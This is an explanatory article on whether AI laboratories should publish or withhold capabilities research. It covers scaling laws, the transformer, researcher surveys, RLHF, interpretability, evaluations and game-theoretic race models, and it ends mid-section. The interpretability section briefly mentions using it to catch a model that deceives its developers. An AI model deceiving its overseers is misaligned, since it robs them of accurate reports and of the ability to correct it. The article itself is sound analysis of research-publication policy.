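# Publishing or Withholding Research That Advances AI Capabilities

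## Background: how AI laboratories came to publish, and why it is now disputed

An AI laboratory that finds a cheaper way to train a stronger model can post a paper, release the code as well, share the finding with a few chosen people, or keep it private and use the advantage itself. For most of the history of machine learning, laboratories routinely published such results. The leading developers have become far more guarded since ChatGPT appeared in 2022 and showed how much money the work could bring in. Supporters of another argument for secrecy, which predates ChatGPT and does not depend on profit, hold that laboratories should keep these results private for everybody's sake, because publishing them brings very powerful AI closer and puts more developers in the race to build it.

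The dispute is about capabilities research, which mainly makes AI systems more capable, or as capable with less computing power. Safety research, by contrast, mainly makes systems easier to understand, direct or keep from causing harm.

### Training a language model

A language model is a very large mathematical function. It takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next token, which is a short word or a fragment of a longer one. Its output depends on its parameters, adjustable numbers that run into the billions in a modern model. The parameters start out random, so the predictions are useless at first. The training program feeds in text from an enormous collection, compares each prediction with the actual next token, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that makes that token more probable. It repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens.

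The measure of error is the loss. If the model gives probability $p$ to the token that actually came next, its error on that token is $-\log p$, and the loss is the average over a text of $T$ tokens:

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

A model that assigned a probability of 1 to the correct token every time would have a loss of zero. One that split its probability evenly between 20 candidates each time, including the correct one, would have a loss of log 20, about 3.0. Developers measure loss on text that they kept out of training, so that memorising the training text does not improve the result. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* describes a team at OpenAI that preferred loss to task-based benchmarks as its core measure, and explains that a slight improvement in loss can bring a disproportionately large change in a model's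 behaviour.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. For the usual kind of language model, a good approximation is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens. Each token costs about two operations per parameter for the prediction and four more for working out the corrections. A model with 10 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens of training text therefore needs about $1.2 \times 10^{22}$ operations. (How best to divide a fixed $C$ between $N$ and $D$ was the question of DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla paper.)

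A scaling law is a formula, fitted to training runs that a laboratory has already done, that predicts the loss of a run it has not done yet. Kaplan and colleagues published the best-known early set in 2020, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. Their plots, which the programming podcast CoRecursive reproduces, show loss on unseen text falling as a power law in compute, in data and in parameters. The simplest version for compute is

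$$L(C) = \left(\frac{C_0}{C}\right)^{\alpha}$$

with $C_0$ and $\alpha$ constants that researchers estimate from experiments. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.05. Ten times the compute then multiplies the loss by $10^{-0.05}$, or about 0.89. That is a fall of 11%, and the next 11% costs another factor of ten.

Improvement through spending alone quickly gets expensive, so better methods are very valuable. A method that reaches the same loss with half the compute has a compute-equivalent gain of two, meaning it helps a laboratory as much as doubling its computing budget would. Rivals can learn such a method from a ten-page paper, which makes it much easier to copy than a data centre.

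### Why the field published

Machine learning grew up largely in universities, where researchers build their careers by publishing. According to Brian Eastwood of MIT Sloan, AI research was split fairly evenly between academia and industry until the early 2000s, after which industry pulled ahead because it had more computing power and data, which also made hiring easier. The people it hired brought academic expectations with them. *Tech companies go dark about AI advances* (Albergotti, 2024) reports that for about a decade, big technology companies drew researchers out of universities with higher pay and a promise that they could go on publishing their breakthroughs. A company that refused to let researchers publish would have been at a disadvantage in hiring.

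Researchers also published to get credit for their work. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, thought it impractical for AI developers to release no source code at all, because researchers had such strong incentives to share some of it, both for recognition and so that others could replicate their results. To share work sooner, researchers in the field routinely post preprints, papers that go online before any journal or conference has reviewed them, sometimes half a year before the official version. When a publisher launched *Nature Machine Intelligence* as a closed-access journal, the community's response was hostile enough that Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, cite it as evidence of how strong the norm of openness was.

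Conference papers show how strong the norm became. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) used language models to check 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences between 2014 and 2024. Among the empirical papers, the share that pointed readers to open code rose from 13% to 69%, and the share with both open code and open data rose from 11% to 64%. Formal rules seem to have had little to do with the increase. Four of the five conferences introduced reproducibility checklists from 2019 onward, but the trend had already begun and did not systematically speed up afterwards. The pattern illustrates a publication norm, which is a shared expectation about what researchers disclose, when and to whom, with little enforcement behind it.

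These figures count only published papers, which seriously limits what they can show about withholding. The share of papers with an industry author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and then fell, though the industry papers that still appeared tended to document their work more fully than academic ones. Coakley and colleagues plausibly suggest that companies may now publish mainly what no longer gives them an edge. A field's published papers can become more open while its most valuable results are never published. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) notes that people who study the field disagree about how open industrial work is, and that there is a worry that industry's dominance has narrowed AI research to fewer tasks and methods.

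### The transformer

The transformer is the standard example of a published result that rivals built on. Eight researchers at Google introduced it in "Attention Is All You Need", a preprint they posted in June 2017 and presented at a conference that December. It was a new architecture, meaning a new way to arrange the calculations inside a model. The leading language models of the time, LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), processed text one token at a time, keeping a running summary. A transformer instead computes how relevant the tokens in a passage are to one another, an operation called attention, and during training it does this for all positions at once. Modern chips are good at doing many calculations in parallel, so developers could train bigger models on more text with the same hardware.

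Others quickly built on the transformer paper. The *LLM History Series* dates both OpenAI's first GPT model and Google's BERT to 2018, and the technology site TechSpot counts Meta's LLaMA and Anthropic's Claude among the later descendants. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin has since admitted that the company underinvested in AI after the paper came out. *Sergey Brin admits Google fumbled developing AI after seminal transformer paper* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2025) concludes that OpenAI built ChatGPT on a discovery Google had shared with everyone.

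This is about as strong as a single case can be as evidence that publication reaches rivals, but it is much weaker evidence about what secrecy would have achieved. Attention was already in use before 2017, and papers on self-attention, the variant at the heart of the transformer, had appeared in 2016. Another group might well have arrived at something similar, though nobody knows how much later. Brin's admission also points to a second cause, since Google had the idea first and did too little with it. Google was learning from OpenAI's publications, too. When Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's eight inventors and then still at Google, was asked in The Batch's *AI Transformed* where ever-larger language models would lead, he began his answer with what OpenAI had been publishing.

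### What researchers thought they owed each other

The best evidence of the field's attitudes before the turn to secrecy is a survey by Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. In September and October 2019 they emailed 3,030 researchers with papers accepted at NeurIPS or ICML, two of the top machine-learning conferences, and 524 (17%) completed at least part of the questionnaire. Each respondent saw three of seven aspects of research, chosen at random, and rated how openly researchers should share them on a scale from 0 ("it doesn't matter") through 3 (researchers "are encouraged to share") to 5 ("it must be shared every time"). Between 143 and 174 people rated each aspect.

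| Aspect of research | Mean rating (0–5) |
|---|---|
| High-level description of methods | 4.81 |
| Results | 4.63 |
| Detailed description of methods | 4.52 |
| Algorithms | 4.30 |
| Code | 3.74 |
| Training data | 3.54 |
| Trained model | 3.46 |

The most support was for sharing a high-level description of methods, which 84% of respondents thought researchers must do every time. Only 22% thought the same about sharing the trained model. Academics and people in industry did not differ significantly in their answers. However, the sample leaned academic, with 80% of respondents working in academia, against 68% of a comparison group who had not replied.

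Of the same researchers, 59% agreed that institutions should practise pre-publication review and 33% disagreed. The questionnaire defined this as a serious discussion of at least an hour, for work with some chance of adverse impacts, that could end in a decision to leave parts of the work unpublished. The ratings in the table suggest that respondents would still oppose withholding capabilities research in general. They were readiest to hold back the finished model and most insistent on sharing methods and results, and a cheaper way to train a model consists almost entirely of a method and the results showing that it works.

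That was in 2019. Albergotti reported that by early 2024 the top AI firms were asking staff to keep their advances secret and, in some cases, to stop publishing papers. A study covered in Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) found that the industry was withholding key information.

### Misuse and acceleration

Leaving commerce aside, people give two reasons for withholding AI research, and discussions of the subject often run them together.

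One reason publication is disputed is the risk of misuse. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a system that generated text, and held back the full version because of "concerns about malicious applications". Some researchers welcomed the conversation this started, while Zachary Lipton suggested that withholding the model was either futile or a way to create hype. OpenAI released the full model about eight months later. The worry in such cases is that a particular person might use a particular system to do harm. Whittlestone and Ovadya point out that delay can help if it gives other people time to build defences, which is how computer security commonly handles newly found flaws.

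The other reason is acceleration. It is hard to name a crime made easier by a training method that halves the cost of reaching a given loss, so a reviewer who considered only malicious use would probably approve its publication. The objection is that publishing it moves the frontier (the most capable systems in existence, and the developers who build them) forward sooner and lets more developers reach it. The concern here is about competent, law-abiding competitors reading the research. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made an early version of this argument. According to Krakovna, he argued that openness about technical information is good in the short term but can do long-term harm by intensifying the race, while openness about strategic information, such as a developer's goals and forecasts, is probably beneficial in both the short and long term.

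Arguments about misuse do not always apply to competition between laboratories. Krakovna considered papers less dangerous to share than code, because it is hard to reconstruct the code from a paper alone; a neural network's results can depend on settings that take a lot of trial and error to get right. That difficulty is a real obstacle for an amateur with bad intentions, but much less of one for a rival laboratory with hundreds of engineers. Learning that a method works may also save the rival a good deal of searching.

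### The argument for withholding

The case for keeping capabilities research private rests on acceleration, and it needs four premises:

1. Publication speeds up other developers. They must get the result appreciably sooner than they would have found it, bought it or pieced it together without the paper.
2. Faster progress, or closer competition between developers, raises the risk of disaster.
3. Withholding is feasible. A laboratory must be able to keep a result from leaking for long enough to matter, and still employ people who want to publish.
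4. The costs of withholding are smaller than its benefits. Whittlestone and Ovadya name one of the larger costs, that reduced openness could concentrate control over AI in a few wealthy research groups and nations.

Someone can accept any three of these and still favour publishing. They are also in tension with one another. If several laboratories are about to make the same discovery, publishing it does little harm and withholding it does little good. If nobody else would find it for years, secrecy delays others the most, but it also gives one developer the longest exclusive advantage.

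## What counts as capabilities research, and which parts of a result can be withheld

A laboratory that wants to keep its capabilities research private must first decide which of its results qualify. The drafters of proposed AI treaties have worked hardest on the wording, because an inspector would have to apply it. *An International Treaty to Implement a Global Compute Cap* defines an "algorithmic improvement" as an advance in AI algorithms, architectures or techniques that either reduces the computing power, data, time or cost of developing advanced AI, or makes AI more capable.

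For most results these come to the same thing. Suppose a new training method multiplies a model's loss by $r$ without changing the compute. Under the simple scaling law $L(C) = (C_0/C)^{\alpha}$, the old method could have reached that loss too, but only with $G$ times the compute, where

$$G = r^{-1/\alpha}$$

With $\alpha$ at 0.05, a method that reduces the loss by 3.4% ($r = 0.966$) has a compute-equivalent gain $G$ of about two. Research counts as capabilities research when its main effect is to raise $G$ above one. The formula does not work for a method that gives models an ability no amount of extra compute would have produced. Such a method also counts, and may matter more.

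Proposals to restrict capabilities research differ on how large a gain must be to count. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI, would restrict training methods that "significantly" raise general capabilities towards superintelligence or "dramatically" cut the computing power needed. It would not restrict work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling. The wording of *Article VIII* on the website If Anyone Builds It covers any improvement to frontier methods that makes models more capable or more efficient. A trick that speeds up training by 2% would fall under the website's wording but presumably not under the draft treaty's.

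Both drafts let a standing body decide which research to prohibit and revise that decision later, which suggests that the drafters did not trust a fixed definition. Governments would have to prevent people from publishing, or even teaching, whatever that body prohibits. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains that limits on large training runs would not be enough because better algorithms keep making it easier to train a dangerous model.

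These definitions classify research by its effects, but it is also common to classify it by its aims. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) sets out the idea that a project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI, and Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* describes capabilities research as work "aimed at making AI systems generally better at any sort of task". One advantage of using aims is that one can ask the researcher about them. But they are the wrong test for decisions about publishing, because a rival who copies a training method gets the same speed-up whatever its inventor intended. Using effects instead requires someone to forecast them before the paper is published, which is very hard for several large areas of safety research.

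### Training from human feedback

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers from a language model. Developers train a second model to predict which answer people will prefer, then adjust the first model so that its answers score well. The resulting assistant is less likely to be abusive or help with a crime. It also follows instructions much better, which customers will pay for.

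Anthropic counts RLHF as safety research, arguing mainly that later safety techniques, including its own Constitutional AI (which trains a model against a list of written principles), would have been impossible without it. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, were more suspicious of RLHF because users prefer smarter models, so training a model on their preferences about summaries and code partly trains it to be smarter. They call such side effects "capabilities externalities" and want researchers to measure them. A team with a new safety method would report its effects on a safety metric and on general ability, and would try to improve the first without improving the second.

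In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether the field's safety benchmarks measure something distinct from general capabilities. They combined the results of 26 chat models on 12 standard ability tests into a single capability score for each model, weighting the tests so that the scores varied as much as possible between models. This score captured about 71% of the variation in the results. They then compared the models' rankings on that score with their rankings on each safety benchmark.

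| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids popular misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that a model judge, standing in for people, rates highly | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Wins users' votes against other models | 62.1% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaves less harmfully in text adventure games | −49.9% |
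| Sycophancy | Does not parrot the user's opinion | −66.8% |

Ordinary capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, and MT-Bench, a standard measure of "alignment with human preferences", behaved like one of them. The more capable models did worse on sycophancy.

These figures describe tests rather than training methods. Bigger models do better at most things, so most scores will rise with capability across a mixed group of models. A particular training method might still raise one of those scores without improving general ability. A high correlation therefore doesn't prove that RLHF is capabilities research, but it does mean that a better MT-Bench score is poor evidence of a safety advance. For a decision about one paper, the before-and-after comparison that Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend is more useful, though it would miss the revenue from the improved product and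 whatever that revenue funds. People who regret the work on RLHF point mainly to ChatGPT and the investment that followed it. Its defenders reply that training on examples of good dialogue would have produced much the same product. Either way, it is hard to justify a blanket policy of publishing a laboratory's work on human preferences.

### Interpretability

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer a trained network into steps that a person can follow. Researchers hope to use it to catch a model that is deceiving them. People trying to build a better architecture would also want to know which parts of the current one are responsible for its performance.

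In a 2023 post on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend, Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan described three ways interpretability could advance capabilities. Making a network easier to understand might also make it more efficient, though they knew of no case. A finding might also inspire someone else's design. Two capabilities papers had already cited Anthropic's work on induction heads (components that continue a pattern from earlier in the text) as a core motivation. Finally, a researcher who can see whether a model has learned a concept needs fewer attempts to teach it.

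Hobbhahn and Chan decide whether to publish a piece of work by weighing how easily it advances alignment against how much people could use it to advance capabilities. They favour publishing by default, because alignment is probably hard enough to need many people building on one another's work, newcomers never see documents that circulate privately, and researchers check their findings more carefully when they expect readers. A paper that finds one more circuit (a group of components that together perform a recognisable operation) can be published freely. Techniques for detecting whether a network represents some concept also seem fairly harmless. A foundational insight into how networks compute could change how everyone builds them, so Hobbhahn and Chan would first show it to a few trusted people. The options for sharing it more widely, from narrowest to widest audience, are a forum post,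 a preprint and a conference paper.

Hobbhahn and Chan also think that the value of interpretability for capabilities is probably proportional to its value for alignment. If so, the ratio between the two is the same for a trivial finding as for a breakthrough, and the criterion alone gives no reason to be more careful with the breakthrough. Other parts of their argument do give a reason. They expect a handful of findings to have most of the impact, good or bad, and nobody can take a finding back once it is on the internet. They also observe that most machine-learning researchers care more about capabilities than alignment, so publicity mostly adds readers who are more interested in using a finding for capabilities.

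The researchers they consulted disagreed. Stephen Casper pointed out that most techniques for making networks more interpretable also make them perform worse, and thought that researchers often shouldn't do work that is too dangerous to publish. Neel Nanda wanted a large and thriving field. He thought the choice of research mattered more than publication rules, and that trying to trace every indirect effect on capabilities would only paralyse people. Nate Soares of MIRI would have liked a big interpretability community that shared all its work internally but kept it from the rest of the world. One commenter called Anthropic's published research on transformer circuits great, but still expected that it had been "pretty harmful to publish".

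Two inspired papers are little evidence of harm, but Hobbhahn and Chan did not find this very reassuring, because interpretability may still have been too weak to be much use to anybody.

Anthropic sorts its research into capabilities, which it generally doesn't publish; "alignment capabilities", such as RLHF; and "alignment science", such as interpretability. One objection was that work in the last two categories can also advance capabilities. Anthropic's interpretability work had helped to inspire Hyena, a Stanford design for an alternative to the transformer that needs less compute. Anthropic had also trained the first version of its Claude model in spring 2022 but kept it for safety research instead of releasing it. If RLHF was a large part of what made Claude good, the company was already withholding the results of "alignment capabilities" research for fear of the consequences. Anthropic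 replied that it regards no area as automatically safe and weighs each release separately, which more or less concedes that the categories can't settle what to publish.

### Evaluations

Although an evaluation measures what a model can do without changing the model, publishing the evaluation can still reveal sensitive information. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) treats some research on assessing dangerous capabilities as an area of mutual interest, but warns that methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities could be sensitive to share.

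It is sensible to separate an evaluation's scores from the methods used to get them. To find out how much a model can do, evaluators often wrap it in software that lets it run code, check the result and try again. If a better wrapper raises the model's success rate on programming tasks from 20% to 40%, the evaluators have found a capability gain that any company could put into a product, and only their purpose makes it safety research. The scores alone are less useful to competitors, whose engineers work with such models every day and already have a good idea of their strengths. Officials and the public can learn much more from the scores. However, an unexpectedly high score can alert a rival that something it had assumed was out of reach is possible.

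### Bostrom's kinds of openness

"Open or closed" is therefore too coarse a choice. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom (2016) treated openness as having many dimensions, each a matter of degree. He noted that even the most open laboratories of the day were far from maximally open, since they could have put always-on webcams and microphones in their offices to let outsiders listen to meetings.

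Bostrom was most confident about sharing safety techniques, which seemed "unambiguously good", at least if it did not spill over too much into other forms of openness. He also generally welcomed openness about a developer's values, goals and governance, because rivals who expect to benefit from one another's success have less reason to compromise on safety. He saw both benefits and risks in openness about capabilities, including forecasts of future progress. It would help society prepare and keep watch, but in some models it makes a race worse.

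Because Bostrom worried about an intensifying race, he was most doubtful about releasing scientific ideas and source code. Data sets raised similar issues, plus privacy, though many are useful for only one application and do little for AI research in general. He allowed an exception for ideas released long before advanced AI arrives, since they would have spread by then anyway. A laboratory could start open and close later, but its early openness would then be worthless as a promise to share the eventual benefits, which was one of the main attractions of openness. The exception is also of little use now to anyone who expects advanced AI within a few years.

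Because of his proviso about safety techniques, his most confident verdict does not straightforwardly apply to RLHF and interpretability, two of the best-known areas of safety research. Disclosing work in either area also contributes to the science of building stronger models.

### The layers of a single result

Bostrom divided openness by subject. A laboratory can also divide a single finding, releasing some parts and withholding others: the fact that something is possible, how well it works, the method, the settings that make the method work, the code, and the weights (the parameter values of the finished model). Working code usually reveals the method and the settings, while weights reveal little about either.

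The most valuable part of a result can be the knowledge that it is possible. GPT-3, the large language model that OpenAI described in 2020, is the usual example. Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao founded EleutherAI that July as an online group for people who wanted to replicate it openly. EleutherAI's *Why Release a Large Language Model* says that more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3's release was done when the paper appeared, because the paper showed how straightforward such a model was to build: "The only secret was that it was possible". Leahy and Black later helped to found Conjecture, an AI safety company with much stricter rules on disclosure, and still held that the danger of large language models came from people knowing that such models were possible and that scaling laws were true.

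GPT-2 fits the same pattern. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* reports that critics complained that its algorithm closely resembled those of existing models and that much of the improvement came from more data and computing power. That was the interesting part for a competitor, because it meant a familiar method would work considerably better if someone paid for more of both.

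The 99% is a guess by a group explaining why it wanted to release a large model of its own. The GPT-3 paper also described the method, so the case doesn't isolate the value of the bare fact. Two of the models that EleutherAI lists as evidence that others were acquiring the technology, Megatron-LM and Turing-NLG, came out before GPT-3. Knowing the secret also didn't give other groups the computers they needed to match GPT-3. EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B, for a time the largest open-source language model in the world, came out in early 2022 with 20 billion parameters, against GPT-3's 175 billion. The claim is most convincing for results like GPT-3, where the method is simple and the doubt is whether it is worth the money, and less so where the method is obscure, since the bare fact is then less useful.

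### An invented example

Suppose a laboratory called Alder normally trains a model with $N$ parameters on $D$ tokens, at a cost of $6ND$ operations. Its researchers find that they can skip most of the text. Two small helper models, each a hundredth of the main model's size, read every passage first and score it, and the main model trains only on the best quarter. To reach the usual loss Alder has to start with twice as much text. Leaving aside the small cost of training the helpers, the bill is

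$$6N \cdot \frac{2D}{4} + 2 \cdot 2 \cdot \frac{N}{100} \cdot 2D = 3ND + 0.08ND = 3.08ND$$

where the first term is training and the second is scoring. The compute-equivalent gain is $6/3.08$, or about 1.95.

Suppose the chief executive of an AI company, Alder, tells a conference that it has halved its training costs by selecting its training text more carefully. A rival, Birch, had considered the same idea, which would cost \$20 million to try seriously and would save \$100 million if it worked. Birch had put the chance of success at 10%, which made the expected saving \$10 million, so it did nothing. After the speech, Birch raises its estimate to 70%, which makes the expected saving \$70 million, and starts the project at once, though it has learned nothing about how to do it. If the executive had mentioned the saving but not the text, Birch would have known only that costs could be halved,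 and would have had dozens of possible methods to investigate. If Alder had cut its prices, Birch might have inferred that much without any announcement.

Next, Alder publishes a chart showing that the method yields a gain of 1.95 for a model with 10 billion parameters and nearly the same for one with 100 billion. Many methods that work on small models work less well on large ones, and without the chart Birch would have needed a very expensive run to find out whether this was one of them. The chart also gives Birch's engineers a target. If their own version gains only 1.3, they know they have missed something and should keep going.

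The method is the scoring rule. One helper model has trained on ordinary text and the other on carefully chosen text, and a passage scores well if the second predicts it much better than the first does. Without this rule, Birch might spend months trying others that sound just as reasonable. For example, it might favour the passages that a model predicts worst and end up collecting garbled web pages.

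Birch still needs to know how big the helpers should be, how much text to keep, and how often to rescore it. The saving disappears if it keeps too much text, and the model sees too narrow a range if it keeps too little. Sixty small experiments at \$50,000 each might find good settings in a month. Birch can easily afford the \$3 million total, which is far more than most university groups could spend.

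The code would save Birch a few weeks, mostly by showing how Alder keeps thousands of chips busy while the helpers do their scoring. Birch has its own training system and would rewrite much of Alder's code anyway. A start-up with five engineers would gain far more, because it could not have built the system itself. Publishing the code would therefore speed up Alder's closest rival only a little, but it would let more developers use the method.

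Anyone with the main model's weights and enough hardware to run it can use and adapt the model without paying for the training. They would learn almost nothing about how Alder made it so cheaply, because the parameters contain no readable record of the passages that training skipped. The helpers' weights would reveal more, even though they are tiny and look harmless to release, because they contain, in usable form, Alder's judgement about which text is worth reading. Once Birch knows the scoring rule, it could run the helpers over its own text the same afternoon.

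## The argument that faster progress and closer races are dangerous

Suppose Alder publishes its scoring rule and Birch uses it to halve its training costs within weeks. Alder's shareholders have lost something, but it isn't obvious that anyone else has, and Birch's customers may even get a cheaper model. This example supports secrecy only if the second premise of the argument for withholding is true, which is that faster progress or closer competition raises the risk of disaster.

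That premise contains two separate claims. The first is that if dangerous systems arrive sooner, people have less time to learn how to make them safe. The second is that a developer is less able to stop and be careful when rivals are close behind. A publication could move every developer ahead by a year without changing the gaps between them, or it could help the others catch up without moving the leader ahead.

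### Less time for safety research

The earlier arrival of advanced AI would do little harm if safety research sped up by as much. Researchers whose work advances both safety and capabilities sometimes defend it by saying it helps safety more. In *a note about differential technological development*, Nate Soares of MIRI rejects this defence because some research can't be sped up by adding people.

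His toy model concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. In the model, making AGI safe takes 1,000 person-years of research. Nine hundred of those split into 180 pieces of five years each, which 180 people could work on at the same time. The other hundred form four pieces that take 25 years each, however many people are available, because each step depends on the one before. If AGI is 26 years away, the researchers finish with a year to spare. If capabilities research brings AGI forward by two years, they don't finish, even if that research also completes all 900 of the parallel person-years.

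Soares expects theoretical work to be mostly serial and observation of existing models to be mostly parallel. He thinks that in mathematics and physics, a generation has often had to grow up with slightly wrong concepts before somebody found better ones. He has also noticed that talented newcomers to his field tend to start a new line of research rather than speed up an existing one, so hiring more of them saves less time than one would hope.

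In the toy model, faster progress matters only if it moves AGI from after the 25-year mark to before it. Losing two years makes no difference if AGI is 30 years away, because the work still gets finished, or if AGI is 15 years away, because the work would not have been finished anyway. The model is more useful if it allows for uncertainty about the date. If AGI is equally likely to arrive at any time between 10 and 40 years from now, the chance of getting the necessary 25 years is 50%. Moving every possible date forward by two years reduces that chance to 43%. Moving it forward by one month, which would be a large effect for a single paper, reduces it by about 0.3 percentage points. That is a small increase in the chance of a very large loss, but it adds up if a whole field publishes everything.

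The 25 years of serial work are a bigger problem for the argument now. According to *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,171 employees of AI companies, the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. If safety needs 25 years of serial work and AGI is five years away, no publication policy will delay it by another 20. The argument from time is strongest for people who think the serial work would take about as long as the time left before AGI.

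Readers of Soares's note raised other doubts. One pointed out that engineering, unlike theory, is easy to divide among many people, as the rapid technological progress of wartime shows. The reply was that nobody yet knows how to align a very capable system even in principle, so there is no well-specified engineering problem to divide. Another reader observed that some safety work has to wait for capable systems. For example, people can interpret most of the learned filters (the patterns a network looks for in an image) in large networks trained on photographs, but not those in small networks trained to recognise handwritten digits. A third hoped for "alignment escape velocity", in which methods good enough for today's models let those models help align the next ones.

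Automated researchers would complicate the model further. A laboratory could run thousands of copies at once, which would make parallel work easy to scale up and leave serial work as the bottleneck. The same bottleneck might slow capabilities research. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* outlines cases in which such limits have no effect on an explosion of progress, slow it, or prevent it. But AI systems might also develop better judgement about which research to pursue much faster than people can, which would shorten serial work too.

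Bostrom was less worried than Soares is about AI arriving sooner. He agreed that faster progress leaves less time to prepare, and argued that more openness would mainly speed up other AI research, because safety researchers already share most of their work. Yet he judged the whole effect "relatively weak", because he did not expect a small increase in openness to change the speed of AI development by much. He put far more weight on how openness affects competition.

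### A smaller lead

When every developer has the same algorithms, they still differ in computing power and data. More of them can then build a system nearly as good as the best one, and Bostrom thought the leader would lose two options as a result.

One benefit of a lead is the option to pause. Suppose a safety mechanism has to fit the particular system it controls, so engineers need six months to design and test it after the rest of the system works. A developer with a year's lead can take that time and stay ahead, but one with a two-month lead would have to let a competitor go first, possibly one that will skip the safety work.

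If the safe version of a system runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe version, a developer far ahead could use the safe one until something better came along, but a developer in a close race would lose the lead by doing so. The more competitors there are near the front, the more likely it is that at least one will go ahead without adequate safeguards, and the harder it is for all of them to agree not to.

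Bostrom uses a simple model in a footnote to show why closed research would leave the race to a few large organisations. Suppose building advanced AI takes several key ideas, and a lone researcher has a 10% chance of having any given one in the time available. A group of ten has a chance of $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65%, of having each idea. If all but one of the ideas have been published, the group is 6.5 times as likely to succeed as the individual. If each must find three ideas unaided, the group is $6.5^3$, or about 275, times as likely to succeed.

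Concern about close races is a reason for the leading laboratory to withhold research, but it can be a reason for a follower to publish. Suppose Alder is ten months ahead of Birch, and Birch discovers a method that would move it forward by six months. If Birch keeps the method secret, the gap shrinks to four months. If Birch publishes and Alder gains as much from the method, the gap stays at ten. Concern about faster progress, by contrast, is a reason for Birch to withhold the method.

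### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the race as a game that can be solved exactly. Each of $n$ teams has a capability $c$, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest $c - s$ builds the first AI, which works with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster.

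A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it and $1 - e$ to every other team, while a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. The number $e$, for "enmity", runs from 0, where teams do not mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A large $\mu$ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners on safety.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team could improve on by changing its own choice alone. The simplest case is the one where no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same $s$, and each wins with probability $1/n$. Suppose one of them lowers its safety by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$. Its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning is worth $se$ more than letting a rival win. On the other hand, in the $1/n$ of cases where it would have won anyway, it now runs an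 extra risk $\varepsilon$ of disaster. In equilibrium the gain and the loss are equal:

$$\frac{\varepsilon\, s e}{\mu} = \frac{\varepsilon}{n} \quad\Rightarrow\quad s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

If this comes out above 1, the teams choose total safety. More teams or more enmity means less safety.

If each team knows only its own capability $x$, weak teams gamble and strong teams are more careful, with $s = x/(en - e + 1)$. If every capability is public, all that matters is the gap $\Delta$ between the best team and the second best. The leader sets $s = \Delta/e$, which is just low enough that the runner-up has nothing to gain by cutting its own precautions to overtake. In both cases $s$ again stops at 1. With $\mu = 2$, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

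| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

The danger increases from top to bottom, as the number of teams goes from two to five, as one would expect. More surprisingly, it also increases from left to right, as the teams know more. A team that has no idea where it stands weighs an average chance of gaining from a shortcut, but a team that knows its rival is level with it has much more to gain.

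However, when enmity is low and skill matters little, it can be safer for every team to know everything than for each to know only about itself. With two teams, $e = 0.2$ and $\mu = 0.5$, the risk is 35% with full information and 72% with private information. The risk is still zero when no team knows anything.

"Information" in this model means knowledge of how capable the teams are, so it is closer to Alder's chart of results than to its scoring rule. The model does not include teams sharing methods, but a natural way to add this is to let sharing narrow the range of capabilities. If sharing halves the range from 2 to 1 for two teams with full enmity and public capabilities, the risk of disaster rises from 42% to 67%.

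However, Armstrong and colleagues also list sharing technologies and discoveries among the ways to build trust, which would lower $e$. If sharing halved the enmity as well as the range, the risk would return to exactly 42%, because with public capabilities it depends only on the number of teams and the ratio of $\mu$ to $e$. Whether publication raises the risk in this model therefore depends on how much sharing reduces enmity, and it is hard to believe that a conference paper would reduce it much between companies competing for the same customers.

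### When sharing changes who wins

Philosophers of science have asked why scientists share their results at all when they are competing to be first. In a model by Michael Strevens, each research group has some probability of eventually making a discovery, spread over the possible dates. He defines a group's "race-clinching probability" as its chance of being first, given that its rival would also have made the discovery eventually.

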